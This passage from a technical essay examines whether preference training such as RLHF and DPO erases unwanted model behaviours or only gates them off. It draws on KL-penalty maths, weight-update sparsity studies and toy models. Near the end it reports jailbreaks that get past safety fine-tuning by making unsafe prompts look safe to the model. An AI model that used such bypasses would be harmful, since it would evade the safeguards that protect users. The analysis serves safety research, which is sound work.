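They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person chooses y_c over y_r with probability σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels:

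$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss puts the trained policy in place of π\* and measures how well that policy predicts the recorded choices. DPO keeps the KL penalty through the reference model's probabilities, which remain in the denominators.

In the worked example, a reward gap of 1 means that people choose the refusal over answer A in σ(1) ≈ 73% of comparisons. A policy fits those choices best when the ratio of the refusal's probability to the answer's has grown by a factor of e¹⁰, the same factor as in the RLHF optimum. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods have identical optimal policies whenever the Bradley–Terry model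 describes people's true choice probabilities.

Preference datasets seldom contain those probabilities. Most record one judgement per pair, and if the refusal always wins, the loss keeps falling as its lead over the answer grows. The best fit then gives the answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this can happen by chance with little data. If people prefer the refusal 80% of the time, three independent comparisons will all favour it about half the time. They argue that RLHF is less prone to this because reward models in practice underfit such data and give finite scores. Real DPO runs do not reach zero either, partly because the gradient shrinks, but the answer's remaining probability then depends on when training stopped rather than on an optimum set by the penalty.

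### When DPO and RLHF coincide

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a condition on the reference model. Let δ be the logarithm of how much likelier a policy makes the chosen response than the rejected one. The ratio formula gives

$$\delta^*=\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, δ\* is negative and the RLHF optimum still favours that response. They conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if δ\* is positive for every pair in the data.

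In the worked example the reward adds 10 to δ, so the condition would fail only if the reference model made the answer more than 22,000 times as likely as the refusal. Ratios of that size are common between long responses, because the probability of each response is the product of hundreds of token probabilities. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that 45.5% of preference pairs violated the condition. The reward added only 0.2 to δ on average, while δ_ref had a standard deviation of 47.

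The condition is less fundamental than they suggest. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof does not need it, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra holds whatever the sign of δ\*. The methods differ because the data is one-sided, which makes DPO's best δ infinite while RLHF's stays finite, whether or not the condition holds. When it fails, the two optima also rank the responses in opposite orders.

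With rewards and a β like these, the RLHF optimum would leave the rejected response more likely than the chosen one in nearly half of the pairs (45.5%). The penalty can therefore be strong enough to prevent suppression as well as deletion.

### What the penalty charges for deletion

The same mathematics shows that the penalty barely protects a behaviour that training does suppress. In the worked example, a policy that always refuses has a divergence of about 0.00002 from π\*. Multiplied by β, this lowers the objective by about 0.000002, compared with a reward gap of 1. The exact optimum requires the knowledge behind A and B, but a policy that retains nothing of either answer scores almost as well.

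Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, separate the loss of a behaviour's probability from the distortion of its content. Divide the possible responses into unwanted ones, with total probability m under the policy and m_ref under the reference model, and all the others. Their decomposition then gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=m\log\frac{m}{m_{\mathrm{ref}}}+(1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{1-m_{\mathrm{ref}}}+m\,D_{\mathrm{unwanted}}+(1-m)\,D_{\mathrm{other}}$$

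where D_unwanted and D_other measure how far the relative probabilities within each group have moved. The cost of distorting the unwanted responses is multiplied by m. In the worked example m falls from 0.3 to about 0.00002, so this protection shrinks by a factor of about 15,000. Making A and B equally likely would cost 0.0018 at the start of training and about a ten-millionth at the optimum.

The old behaviour may survive even if the KL penalty doesn't preserve it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if the behaviour had its own separate weights and was already correct, the gradient on those weights would be exactly zero. The weights would then stay the same without a penalty to hold them in place. Real networks share weights between behaviours, so this result is an idealisation.

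In practice the protection is even weaker, because training software estimates the penalty from sampled responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the software compares the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities for each token the policy generated. A response that the policy never samples adds nothing to the estimate. If all 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's final stage resembled the worked example, and the optimal policy sampled one reply to each, there would be a better than even chance that none of the replies was A or B.

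### Beyond the training prompts and short of the optimum

The formula for π\* applies only to prompts in the training set. The penalty may still have some effect elsewhere, since a network that stays close to its reference on one prompt often does so on similar ones, but this isn't guaranteed. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations made models significantly worse at commonsense and mathematics tests, both with DPO and with IPO, a variant whose loss gives each pair a finite target. A method with a separate KL term maintained the scores. Evidently, the reference ratios on the preference pairs failed to protect abilities that those pairs did not exercise.

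A strong penalty can preserve the variety of a model's responses on the prompts it covers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested this in a 500-million-parameter model, using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. On one task, the diversity score started at 0.91 and was 0.93 after training with a KL penalty of β = 0.3, compared with 0.56 for a method that replayed earlier correct solutions. On a mathematics task, the same β reduced the share of problems solved within eight attempts to 21%, compared with 82% for replay. These results support the view for responses that remain common, but the experiments did not test whether the penalty preserves responses that training has made very rare.

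Real training runs also stop before they reach π\*. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two schedules that would have the same optimal policy if every stage converged. One periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy, and the other kept the original reference but lowered β correspondingly. The first performed better, so the formula alone does not determine which policy training produces.

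Unwanted responses can also keep some probability for a reason unrelated to the penalty. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trained a small model to complete "This man is a" without swearing. They limited completions to two tokens so they could calculate the exact probability of a bad one. Standard reinforcement learning lowered that probability quickly at first and then little further, even though these runs had no KL penalty. This training directly lowers a response's probability only when the policy samples it, and the policy soon produced few bad completions. When Zhao and colleagues used a second model to search for bad completions, the probability fell much further with almost no change in average reward.

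## The view that the weight changes are too small to erase much

The KL penalty barely discourages erasing a behaviour that has already become rare, so if the mechanism behind it survives, there may be another reason. One explanation that doesn't depend on the penalty is that preference optimisation changes the weights too little to erase much. Pretraining stores knowledge in a model's weights over trillions of tokens. Preference optimisation then uses perhaps a million comparisons and a low learning rate, which should leave most of that knowledge in place.

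"Slight" can mean that an update carries little information, changes few weights, changes them in few directions, or is small in overall size. Researchers have measured all of these, and an update can be small in one sense and large in another.

### How little a reward tells the model

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues, gives the argument from information. It concerns policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning that includes PPO. The model writes a response y to a prompt x, and the software computes an advantage A, which is how much better the response scored than expected. The update is then proportional to

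$$G=A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes y more likely. The software can compute it from the model alone, without knowing anything about what people want. Whatever the update reveals about the reward function R must therefore come through the single number A:

$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\le H(A)$$

Here I is shared information, and H(A) is the average number of bits needed to record A. For a pass-or-fail reward, H(A) is at most one bit per response, regardless of the response's length or the model's size.

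In one of the experiments, Llama 3.1 8B answered about 10,000 maths problems 32 times each, so the rewards could supply at most 320,000 bits. The researchers trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns an added matrix BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Their shared narrow dimension is the rank, the number of independent directions in which training can change W. Even at rank 1, the model's adapters contain 3 million trainable numbers, far more than are needed to store 320,000 bits. Rank-1 adapters learned the maths as well as full training did, as predicted. In SFT, where each token carries about one bit, low-rank adapters fell behind full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

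Learning human preferences also seems to take little capacity. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an RLHF experiment with PPO on LLaMA-7B in which low-rank adapters matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the strongest directions of each frozen weight matrix and recombines them using a short list of trainable numbers, which many matrices can share. With 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on school maths problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and SFT reached 84%.

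Some of that gain may be due to format, because the paper also lists a score of 88.2% from another group's tests of the same untrained model. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining. But averaged across six harder tests, training 196 parameters still achieved 87% of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

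Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only its style had to change, for example towards longer answers. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) cites, with the same interpretation, an earlier result in which training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed half of a performance gap. If so, a model's behaviour can change a lot without much change to what it knows. However, these experiments drew out abilities and did not test suppression.

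### What the information argument leaves out

Thinking Machines warn that the limit of one bit per response may apply only to policy-gradient methods. It holds for them because the policy generates the text itself. The limit is harder to apply to DPO, because the two responses a person chooses between often come from other models. The choice provides at most one bit, but the gradient also carries information about how those models write.

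More fundamentally, the argument limits only what training can learn, not what it can destroy. A very short message can identify something to delete if the network already represents it as a unit. The gradient of a long response also contains a lot of sampling noise, which carries no information about the reward but still moves the weights. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, noise of this general kind eventually wore away the unused grammar rules.

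The 13 numbers trained with TinyLoRA each shift almost every weight in the matrices they control, so many more than 13 weights change. To find out how much of a network ordinary training alters, we have to compare its weights before and after training.

### Most weights appear not to change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared publicly released models before and after training. They measured update sparsity, the share of weights that training leaves unchanged, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Sparsity ranged from 68.5% to 96.0% across the ten models in their main comparison, which covers both preference optimisation and reinforcement learning on maths. After supervised fine-tuning, it was only 6% to 15%.

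The choice of tolerance affects some models much more than others. This table gives five of the results under the standard tolerance and under one a thousand times stricter. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad.

| Trained model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
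|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |

The changed weights were spread fairly evenly across the layers and matrices, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated update rank for four models, and found that it averaged 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. Unlike a LoRA update, an update to a fifth of the weights can therefore affect almost every direction in a matrix.

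To test whether the changed weights were the important ones, the researchers repeated two training runs, updating only those weights and freezing the rest. One run used DPO and the other used PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method that also rewards intermediate steps in a solution. The new models scored at least as well as the originals on every test, and no weight differed from its value in the original run by more than 0.0001. The choice of weights was also partly repeatable, since two DPO runs with different random seeds had about 60% of their changed weights in common, compared with 37% expected by chance.

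The KL penalty does not explain the sparsity. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Lee and colleagues conjectured that the penalty kept GPT-2's weight changes small and scattered. The GRPO result counts against extending that conjecture to the number of weights that change.

The sparsity of an update seems to depend more on how close the training text is to what the model would write anyway. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, and a version that repeatedly sampled new answers left 69.4% unchanged. DPO on responses far from what the model would write left only 6.8% and 7.7% unchanged in two cases, about the same as ordinary SFT. The suggested reason is that a response to which the model already assigns high probability requires little adjustment.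 Many of these comparisons use released models that may differ in other ways, and Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that several causes could be interacting. Even so, the DPO results are a reason not to treat sparse updates as a property of preference optimisation itself.

Longer training changes more weights, though there may be a limit. In the PRIME run, sparsity (the share of weights left unchanged) fell and then levelled off at around 80%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 reinforcement learning steps, still had 86% of its weights unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that sparsity declined as PPO training continued.

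### Rounding and learning rates

Some weights that appear unchanged have moved too little for the change to be stored. Most released models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant decimal digits. Rounding returns a weight to its old value unless it moves by roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of its size.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that a fixed tolerance is unsuitable for this format. A tolerance of 0.00001, for example, treats a weight as unchanged even if it doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. They counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value stayed identical. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged in twelve models, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT in three. Most of the twelve are newer than the models in the earlier study, so the stricter test alone does not explain the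 lower figures.

When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity largely disappears when the software stores weights in 32 bits. Many of the weights that seemed unchanged must therefore have been receiving small updates.

Over 1,000 steps with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 0.02 moves by roughly 0.001, or 5%, if its gradient keeps the same sign. If the gradient changes sign at random, the weight moves by only about 0.00003, or 0.16%, and rounding hides the change. At a learning rate of 0.00002, random movement alone comes to about 3% and shows up clearly.

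*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) collected the learning rates behind the models that Mukherjee and colleagues had compared. SFT used rates from 0.000002 to 0.00002, while the PPO model used 0.000001 and the PRIME model 0.0000005. In the PRIME model's family, the rate for SFT was 40 times the rate for the reinforcement learning that followed. The contrast between the two kinds of training is therefore partly due to different learning rates. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) likewise identifies the learning rate as the main control on sparsity. The optimiser also matters. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found much sparser updates with plain gradient descent than with Adam, which enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients.

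A capability's survival depends little on whether a weight stayed exactly the same or moved by a tenth of a percent. The overall size of the change is the better measure, and it can also differ widely between methods. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) examined on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's judgement of the model's own responses. In a matched comparison, this changed the weights by 0.05% of their overall norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), while SFT on fixed data changed them by 0.83%. Models that learn from their own responses often have small updates, but the same paper reports an unusually large and dense update in JustRL, a model trained by reinforcement learning.

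### The three gates of Zhu and colleagues

Five models were trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. Their visible weight changes overlapped more than chance would predict and formed stripes along particular rows and columns. Rounding cannot explain why the changes fall in similar places. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to three "gates", which are constraints on the training process, unlike the gates inside a network that switch stored computations on and off.

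Their first gate limits the size of each step. Reinforcement learning reweights responses that the current policy already produces, so it has no distant text to imitate. Many algorithms also clip the update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, which has a similar effect to a KL penalty even when the objective contains none. If one step changes the policy by a KL divergence of at most K, then approximately

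$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\le\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where μ is a lower bound on how strongly the response probabilities react to the weight changes being made. Like the KL penalty, this limit hardly restrains weights that have little effect on the responses to training prompts, because μ is then close to zero. The bound also applies to a single step. In a run without a penalty, Zhu and colleagues saw the divergence from the starting model rise steadily.

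The second gate determines where the step goes. Any weight matrix W can be broken down into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value, σ. A few strong directions usually account for a large part of what the matrix does. Standard results limit how much an update ΔW can disturb them:

$$|\sigma_k(W+\Delta W)-\sigma_k(W)|\le\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2,\qquad \sin\Theta_k\le\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2}{\sigma_k(W)-\sigma_{k+1}(W)}$$

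Here ‖ΔW‖₂ is the greatest length that the update ΔW can give a unit vector, and Θ_k is the largest angle through which the space of the k strongest directions rotates. If the update is small compared with the gap between the kth singular value and the next, that space hardly rotates.

The third gate is the rounding already described. It hides the smallest weight changes, so an update that mostly changes certain regions appears to leave the rest untouched.

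Measurements fit the second gate fairly well. In Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning left the singular values nearly unchanged and rotated the main directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. Zhu and colleagues also identified the "principal weights", the largest entries in a version of each matrix rebuilt from its strongest directions. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than expected by chance.

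The evidence that the pretrained structure causes this pattern is weaker. To test it, the researchers rotated or rearranged parts of two attention layers without changing the network's outputs, then trained the model again. In the altered layers, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level. But rotating or rearranging a matrix also changes what each of its entries represents, so the overlap would probably have fallen even if training had modified the same computations as before.

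Training through the principal weights is also less harmful than the theory might suggest. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the principal half of the weights in a small model, its average maths score was 53.8%, compared with 55.4% when they trained the other half and 57.4% when they trained all the weights. In *GeoRA*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested PiSSA, an adapter that starts from the strongest directions in the weights. Its performance collapsed late in training at an aggressive learning rate, which is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' account. But in the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, it outscored ordinary LoRA on all four maths tests.

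Most of this work concerns rewards for verifiable answers, such as correct solutions to maths problems, rather than human preferences. Zhu and colleagues also examined two preference-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained with DPO and one with SimPO, a variant without a reference model. The main directions in both models were also stable. But neither method learns from fresh samples of the current policy, so the argument for the first gate does not cover them.

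Even if the pattern holds for preference optimisation, it may do little to preserve the behaviour that developers want to remove. The strongest directions in a weight matrix probably serve many tasks at once. A narrow behaviour, such as insulting people, could depend mostly on weaker directions, which is where reinforcement learning makes its changes according to the theory.

### A 3% change that removes a feature completely

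Simple algebra shows why a small update is not necessarily a harmless one. Suppose a matrix W, with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, turns an input **x** into a vector that the network adds to the residual stream. Let **u** be a direction of length one in that stream, and suppose that a feature is present to the extent that the output points along **u**. The matrix contributes **u**ᵀW**x** to the feature. Now replace W with

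$$W'=(I-\mathbf{u}\mathbf{u}^{\top})W$$

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The new contribution is

$$\mathbf{u}^{\top}W'\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{u}^{\top}W\mathbf{x}-(\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}^{\top}W\mathbf{x}=0$$

because **u**ᵀ**u** = 1. This holds for every input. No prompt can make W′ write the feature, and no change to a key or an offset elsewhere can restore it through this matrix. Outputs at right angles to **u** are exactly what they were.

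The change to the matrix is −**u**(**u**ᵀW). It has rank one, and its norm is the length of **u**ᵀW. If W is about equally strong in all 1,024 output directions, then each direction accounts for 1/1,024 of the squared norm, and

$$\frac{\lVert W'-W\rVert_F}{\lVert W\rVert_F}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1024}}=\frac{1}{32}\approx 3.1\%$$

The cosine similarity between the old and new matrices is 0.9995. So the high similarity of GPT-2's weights before and after DPO would not by itself have ruled out a deletion. Lee and colleagues could rule it out because they also checked the toxic value vectors one by one.

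The edit has to reach every matrix that writes the feature, and there may be many. The change to each matrix would still have rank one, and its relative size would be smaller in wider networks, at 1.6% for a matrix with 4,096 output directions.

Update sparsity is no more reliable as a sign that capabilities are intact. This edit generally changes nearly every weight in the matrix, so an update with very low sparsity can remove a single feature. If **u** lines up with one coordinate of the residual stream, the same formula sets one row to zero and leaves 99.9% of the weights unchanged, but it removes the feature just as completely.

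### What size and rank can explain

The example relies on an edit aimed at one feature. If a change of the same size points in a random direction, its effect spreads over all 1,024 output directions, so each receives about 1/1,024 of the squared change. This distorts every feature of average strength by about 3% and removes none. The measured updates are even smaller, at 0.05% of the norm, and random movement of that size would hardly affect any feature of ordinary strength.

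The view is strongest for preference optimisation at a low learning rate on text close to the model's own, which probably moves the weights too little to destroy much by accident. This can be tested, since accidental damage should then grow with higher learning rates, longer runs and training text further from what the model would write.

The size of an update also puts some limit on deliberate deletion. Removing a feature of average strength from our matrix takes a change of at least 3.1%, because any edit that sets **u**ᵀW to zero must be at least as large as **u**ᵀW. The updates measured in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* are well below this. Even if a 0.05% update to a network of 200 equally large matrices were concentrated in one of them, it would change that matrix by only 0.7%. But weak features take less to remove, and a behaviour that matters a lot to users may depend on a direction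 that contributes very little to the norm. The size of weight changes has also predicted forgetting poorly in practice.

The rank of an update is less informative than its size. Rank counts even directions in which the weights barely changed, so an update rank above 99% doesn't show that training reworked the whole matrix. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by keeping only the strongest direction of each matrix's update and scaling it up to the size of the full update. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), the resulting models reasoned virtually as well as the fully trained ones. A low rank wouldn't show that an update erased little either, since a rank-one change was enough to delete a feature.

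However, gradient steps push specifically against unwanted responses, so even small weight changes could in principle erase the features behind those responses, especially weak features. To explain why they don't, we need to know which weights the gradient pushes on and for how long.

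## The view that gradients switch knowledge off more readily than they rewrite it

Training can make a behaviour rarer by rewriting the knowledge it depends on, by closing a gate that controls whether that knowledge is used, or both. According to the gating view, gradient descent mostly closes the gate, because a small change there lowers the output more than an equally small change to the knowledge. A toy model makes this reasoning precise and shows when gradient descent mostly rewrites the knowledge instead.

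### A gate and a store of knowledge

The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An output f depends on a gate g, which is a single number, and on stored knowledge **v**, which is a vector:

$$f=g\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h})$$

The input **h** has length one and never changes. Write L′ for the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises as f rises. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the two factors change at the rates

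$$\frac{dg}{dt}=-L'\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}),\qquad \frac{d\mathbf{v}}{dt}=-L'\,g\,\mathbf{h}$$

The speed of each factor depends on the size of the other, so a small gate in front of a large store of knowledge moves quickly while the knowledge moves slowly. Multiplying the first equation by 2g, and taking the dot product of the second with 2**v**, gives the same result both times:

$$\frac{d(g^2)}{dt}=-2L'f=\frac{d\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}{dt}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad g^2-\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2\ \text{stays constant}$$

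If **v** starts parallel to **h**, with g = 1 and ‖**v**‖ = 5, the output is 5 and the constant g² − ‖**v**‖² is 1 − 25 = −24. When training drives the output to zero, the knowledge vector **v** cannot shrink to zero, because g² would then have to equal −24. Instead, the gate g falls to zero, which leaves ‖**v**‖ at √24, or about 4.90, only 2% below its starting value.

If g starts at 5 and ‖**v**‖ at 1, the constant is +24 and the outcome reverses. The gate ends at 4.90 and the knowledge vanishes, because the factor that starts smaller reaches zero.

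The gradient on the knowledge is proportional to g, so it shrinks as the gate closes. Noise in that gradient shrinks in the same proportion, so a closed gate would also protect the knowledge from accidental damage. Pushing the output below zero doesn't erase the knowledge either. In the first example, if the loss lowers the output from 5 to −5, the gate moves to −1 and the knowledge returns to its full length of 5.

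The same model can reproduce the result of Deeb and Roger's retraining test, in which facts came back without being retaught. Suppose **v** also stores a second fact, which the network reads with an input at right angles to **h**. Training on **h** never alters that part of **v**, but closing the shared gate suppresses both facts. Further training on **h** reopens the gate, and the second fact returns with the first. If the knowledge had been the smaller factor, training would have erased the first fact and left the second fully accessible.

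### What decides which factor gives way

This model comes from research on how networks learn in the first place. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solved it exactly in *Get rich quick* to study how the starting weights affect what a network learns. They also let the two factors have different learning rates, η_g and η_v, and the quantity that stays constant is then η_v g² − η_g‖**v**‖². In the first example above, training would erase the knowledge if the learning rate for **v** were more than 25 times the gate's.

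Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved a similar law for larger networks in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*. In fully connected networks with linear, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations and any differentiable loss, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared length of each neuron's incoming weights and that of its outgoing weights. In a feed-forward block, the incoming weights are the neuron's key and the outgoing weights are its value vector. The proof does not cover GELU, the activation function in GPT-2. In the gated blocks of newer models, each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, and the law holds exactly between the value vector and the set that does not pass through the activation function, because the neuron's output is proportional to each.

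The theorem poses a problem for the gating view. Du and colleagues point out that if a network starts with small weights, the difference starts small and stays small. Pretraining would then leave keys and value vectors about equally long, with no obvious reason for later training to change one more than the other.

But the outcome depends on how far each vector points in the relevant direction, not on its overall length. Suppose an active ReLU neuron has key **k** and value vector **v**, the input **x** has length one, and the loss pushes the neuron's output along a direction **u**, also of length one. Only a = **k**·**x** and b = **v**·**u** matter, and gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. If both vectors have length 5 and the key has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the input, a is 1. If the value vector points straight at the insult that the loss penalises, b is 5. These are the numbers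 of the first example, so the neuron switches off and its value vector stays almost unchanged. A neuron whose key matches the input closely, but whose value vector contributes only a little to the insult, would lose that contribution instead of switching off. The neurons most dedicated to an unwanted behaviour are therefore likely to switch off, while those that contribute to it only incidentally are less likely to.

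Real training also departs from gradient flow. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extends the theory of conservation laws to attention layers and residual connections, and shows that stochastic gradient descent follows these laws approximately, with an error that scales as the square of the step size. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, reduces the difference between the factors over time but does not change which one is larger.

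Adam is a bigger problem. Marcotte and colleagues analysed a simplified version that moves every weight by the same distance at each step and takes only the direction from the gradient. In a two-layer linear network they found no conserved quantity, except when each layer consists of a single number. Applied to the toy model, this version of Adam can reverse the result:

| Training rule | Gate, start | Knowledge, start | Gate, end | Knowledge, end |
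|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4.90 |
| Gradient flow | 5 | 1 | 4.90 | 0 |
| Gradient flow | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified Adam, knowledge in one weight | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Simplified Adam, knowledge in 100 equal weights | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, each of the 100 weights starts at 0.5 and **h** has equal entries, so the weights all reach zero while the gate is still half open. A key has as many weights as a value vector, so Adam gives neither this particular advantage. A gate consisting of a single bias would be much less likely to close first. The mathematics therefore makes gating plausible but not inevitable, and the case for it depends on evidence from trained networks.

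### Wrappers in small networks

The best-known experiments are in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). In one, they pretrained small transformers to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the questions were about the letter a and 0.1% about b. They fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings that usually or always contained exactly one more b than a. When a string has exactly one more b than a, a model can answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one.

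The fine-tuned models learned this shortcut. They did well only on test strings with the same regularity and stopped giving correct counts for a. But in models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, one hundredth of the average in pretraining, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the count of a and worsened the count of b. A linear probe could also recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers. Jain and colleagues call the small added computation a wrapper and usually found it in the second half of the network.

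This is a clear case of new behaviour built on top of an old computation. It is weaker evidence about unwanted behaviour. The shortcut depends on the count of a, so training favoured keeping that computation, but a model that refuses to insult people has no comparable use for its ability to write insults.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They pretrained models to write children's stories with requested features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. The control was a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. Under one of the three fine-tuning protocols, 12% of the stories still contained a twist, the same as for the control. The researchers then trained all the models to write twists:

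| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, run 1 | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, run 2 | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two runs used different learning rates. Nearly every reported percentage is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that the researchers classified only about 16 stories each time, so individual percentages are noisy. The loss is a steadier measure and supports the same conclusion. Within 30 to 300 steps, the suppressed models reached a lower loss on stories with twists than the control ever did.

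The ability to write twists had clearly survived, but this alone does not show that a gate had switched it off. The other two protocols left twists in 31% to 69% of stories, so they had barely suppressed the behaviour.

The learning rate also mattered. The researchers built some transformers by compiling a known program into the weights, so they could inspect the attention pattern directly. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the model still attended to the letter it had originally counted. At a higher rate, and with no shortcut available, the attention pattern changed. At least in this setting, preserving the old computation depended on low learning rates and useful shortcuts, and was not a general property of gradient descent.

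### A change that acts mainly on unsafe requests

A safety wrapper has to react to the request, because a model should explain the history of bombs but refuse to design one. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial language with this structure. Each prompt combines a task, like "design", with material to perform it on, like "bicycle" or "bomb", and only certain combinations are unsafe. They trained small transformers to do all the tasks, then taught them to output a special token instead of answering unsafe prompts. For this second stage, they compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and an unlearning method that also lowers the probability of the unsafe answer.

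All three methods separated the activations for safe and unsafe prompts, most strongly in the deeper layers. To find the cause, the researchers examined the weight change ΔW in the first matrix (the keys) of the last two feed-forward blocks. The product of ΔW and the activations was large for unsafe prompts and almost zero for safe ones. The separation was larger with DPO and unlearning than with supervised training, but the mechanism looked the same.

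They also scaled ΔW up and down. Adding more than the full ΔW made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its answers to safe prompts, which is good evidence that ΔW produces the refusals.

They also found that the vectors ΔW produced lay mostly outside the range of vectors that the old matrix could produce. This is only weak evidence that the training added its filter alongside the existing computation, because the hidden layer in a standard block is four times as wide as the residual stream. The old matrix can therefore reach at most a quarter of the available directions, and even a random update would fall mostly outside its range. The comparison with ordinary instruction training is better evidence, since those updates overlapped more with the old matrix.

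The jailbreak results are consistent with safety training acting as a gate. Different jailbreaks succeeded against a DPO-trained model at rates from 31.5% to 97.2%. Successful ones produced activations close to those of safe prompts, and ΔW had little effect on them. The model then carried out the unsafe task, so it still had the ability to do so.

Tests on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 500 natural-language instructions, found a similar separation between safe and unsafe requests. They compared pretrained models with Meta's chat versions, so they cannot isolate the effect of safety training. The study also only partly tests the gating view's central claim. It shows that keys changed in a way that filters unsafe requests, but its main analysis does not compare this with how much the value vectors changed.

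### Fine-tuning as a steering vector

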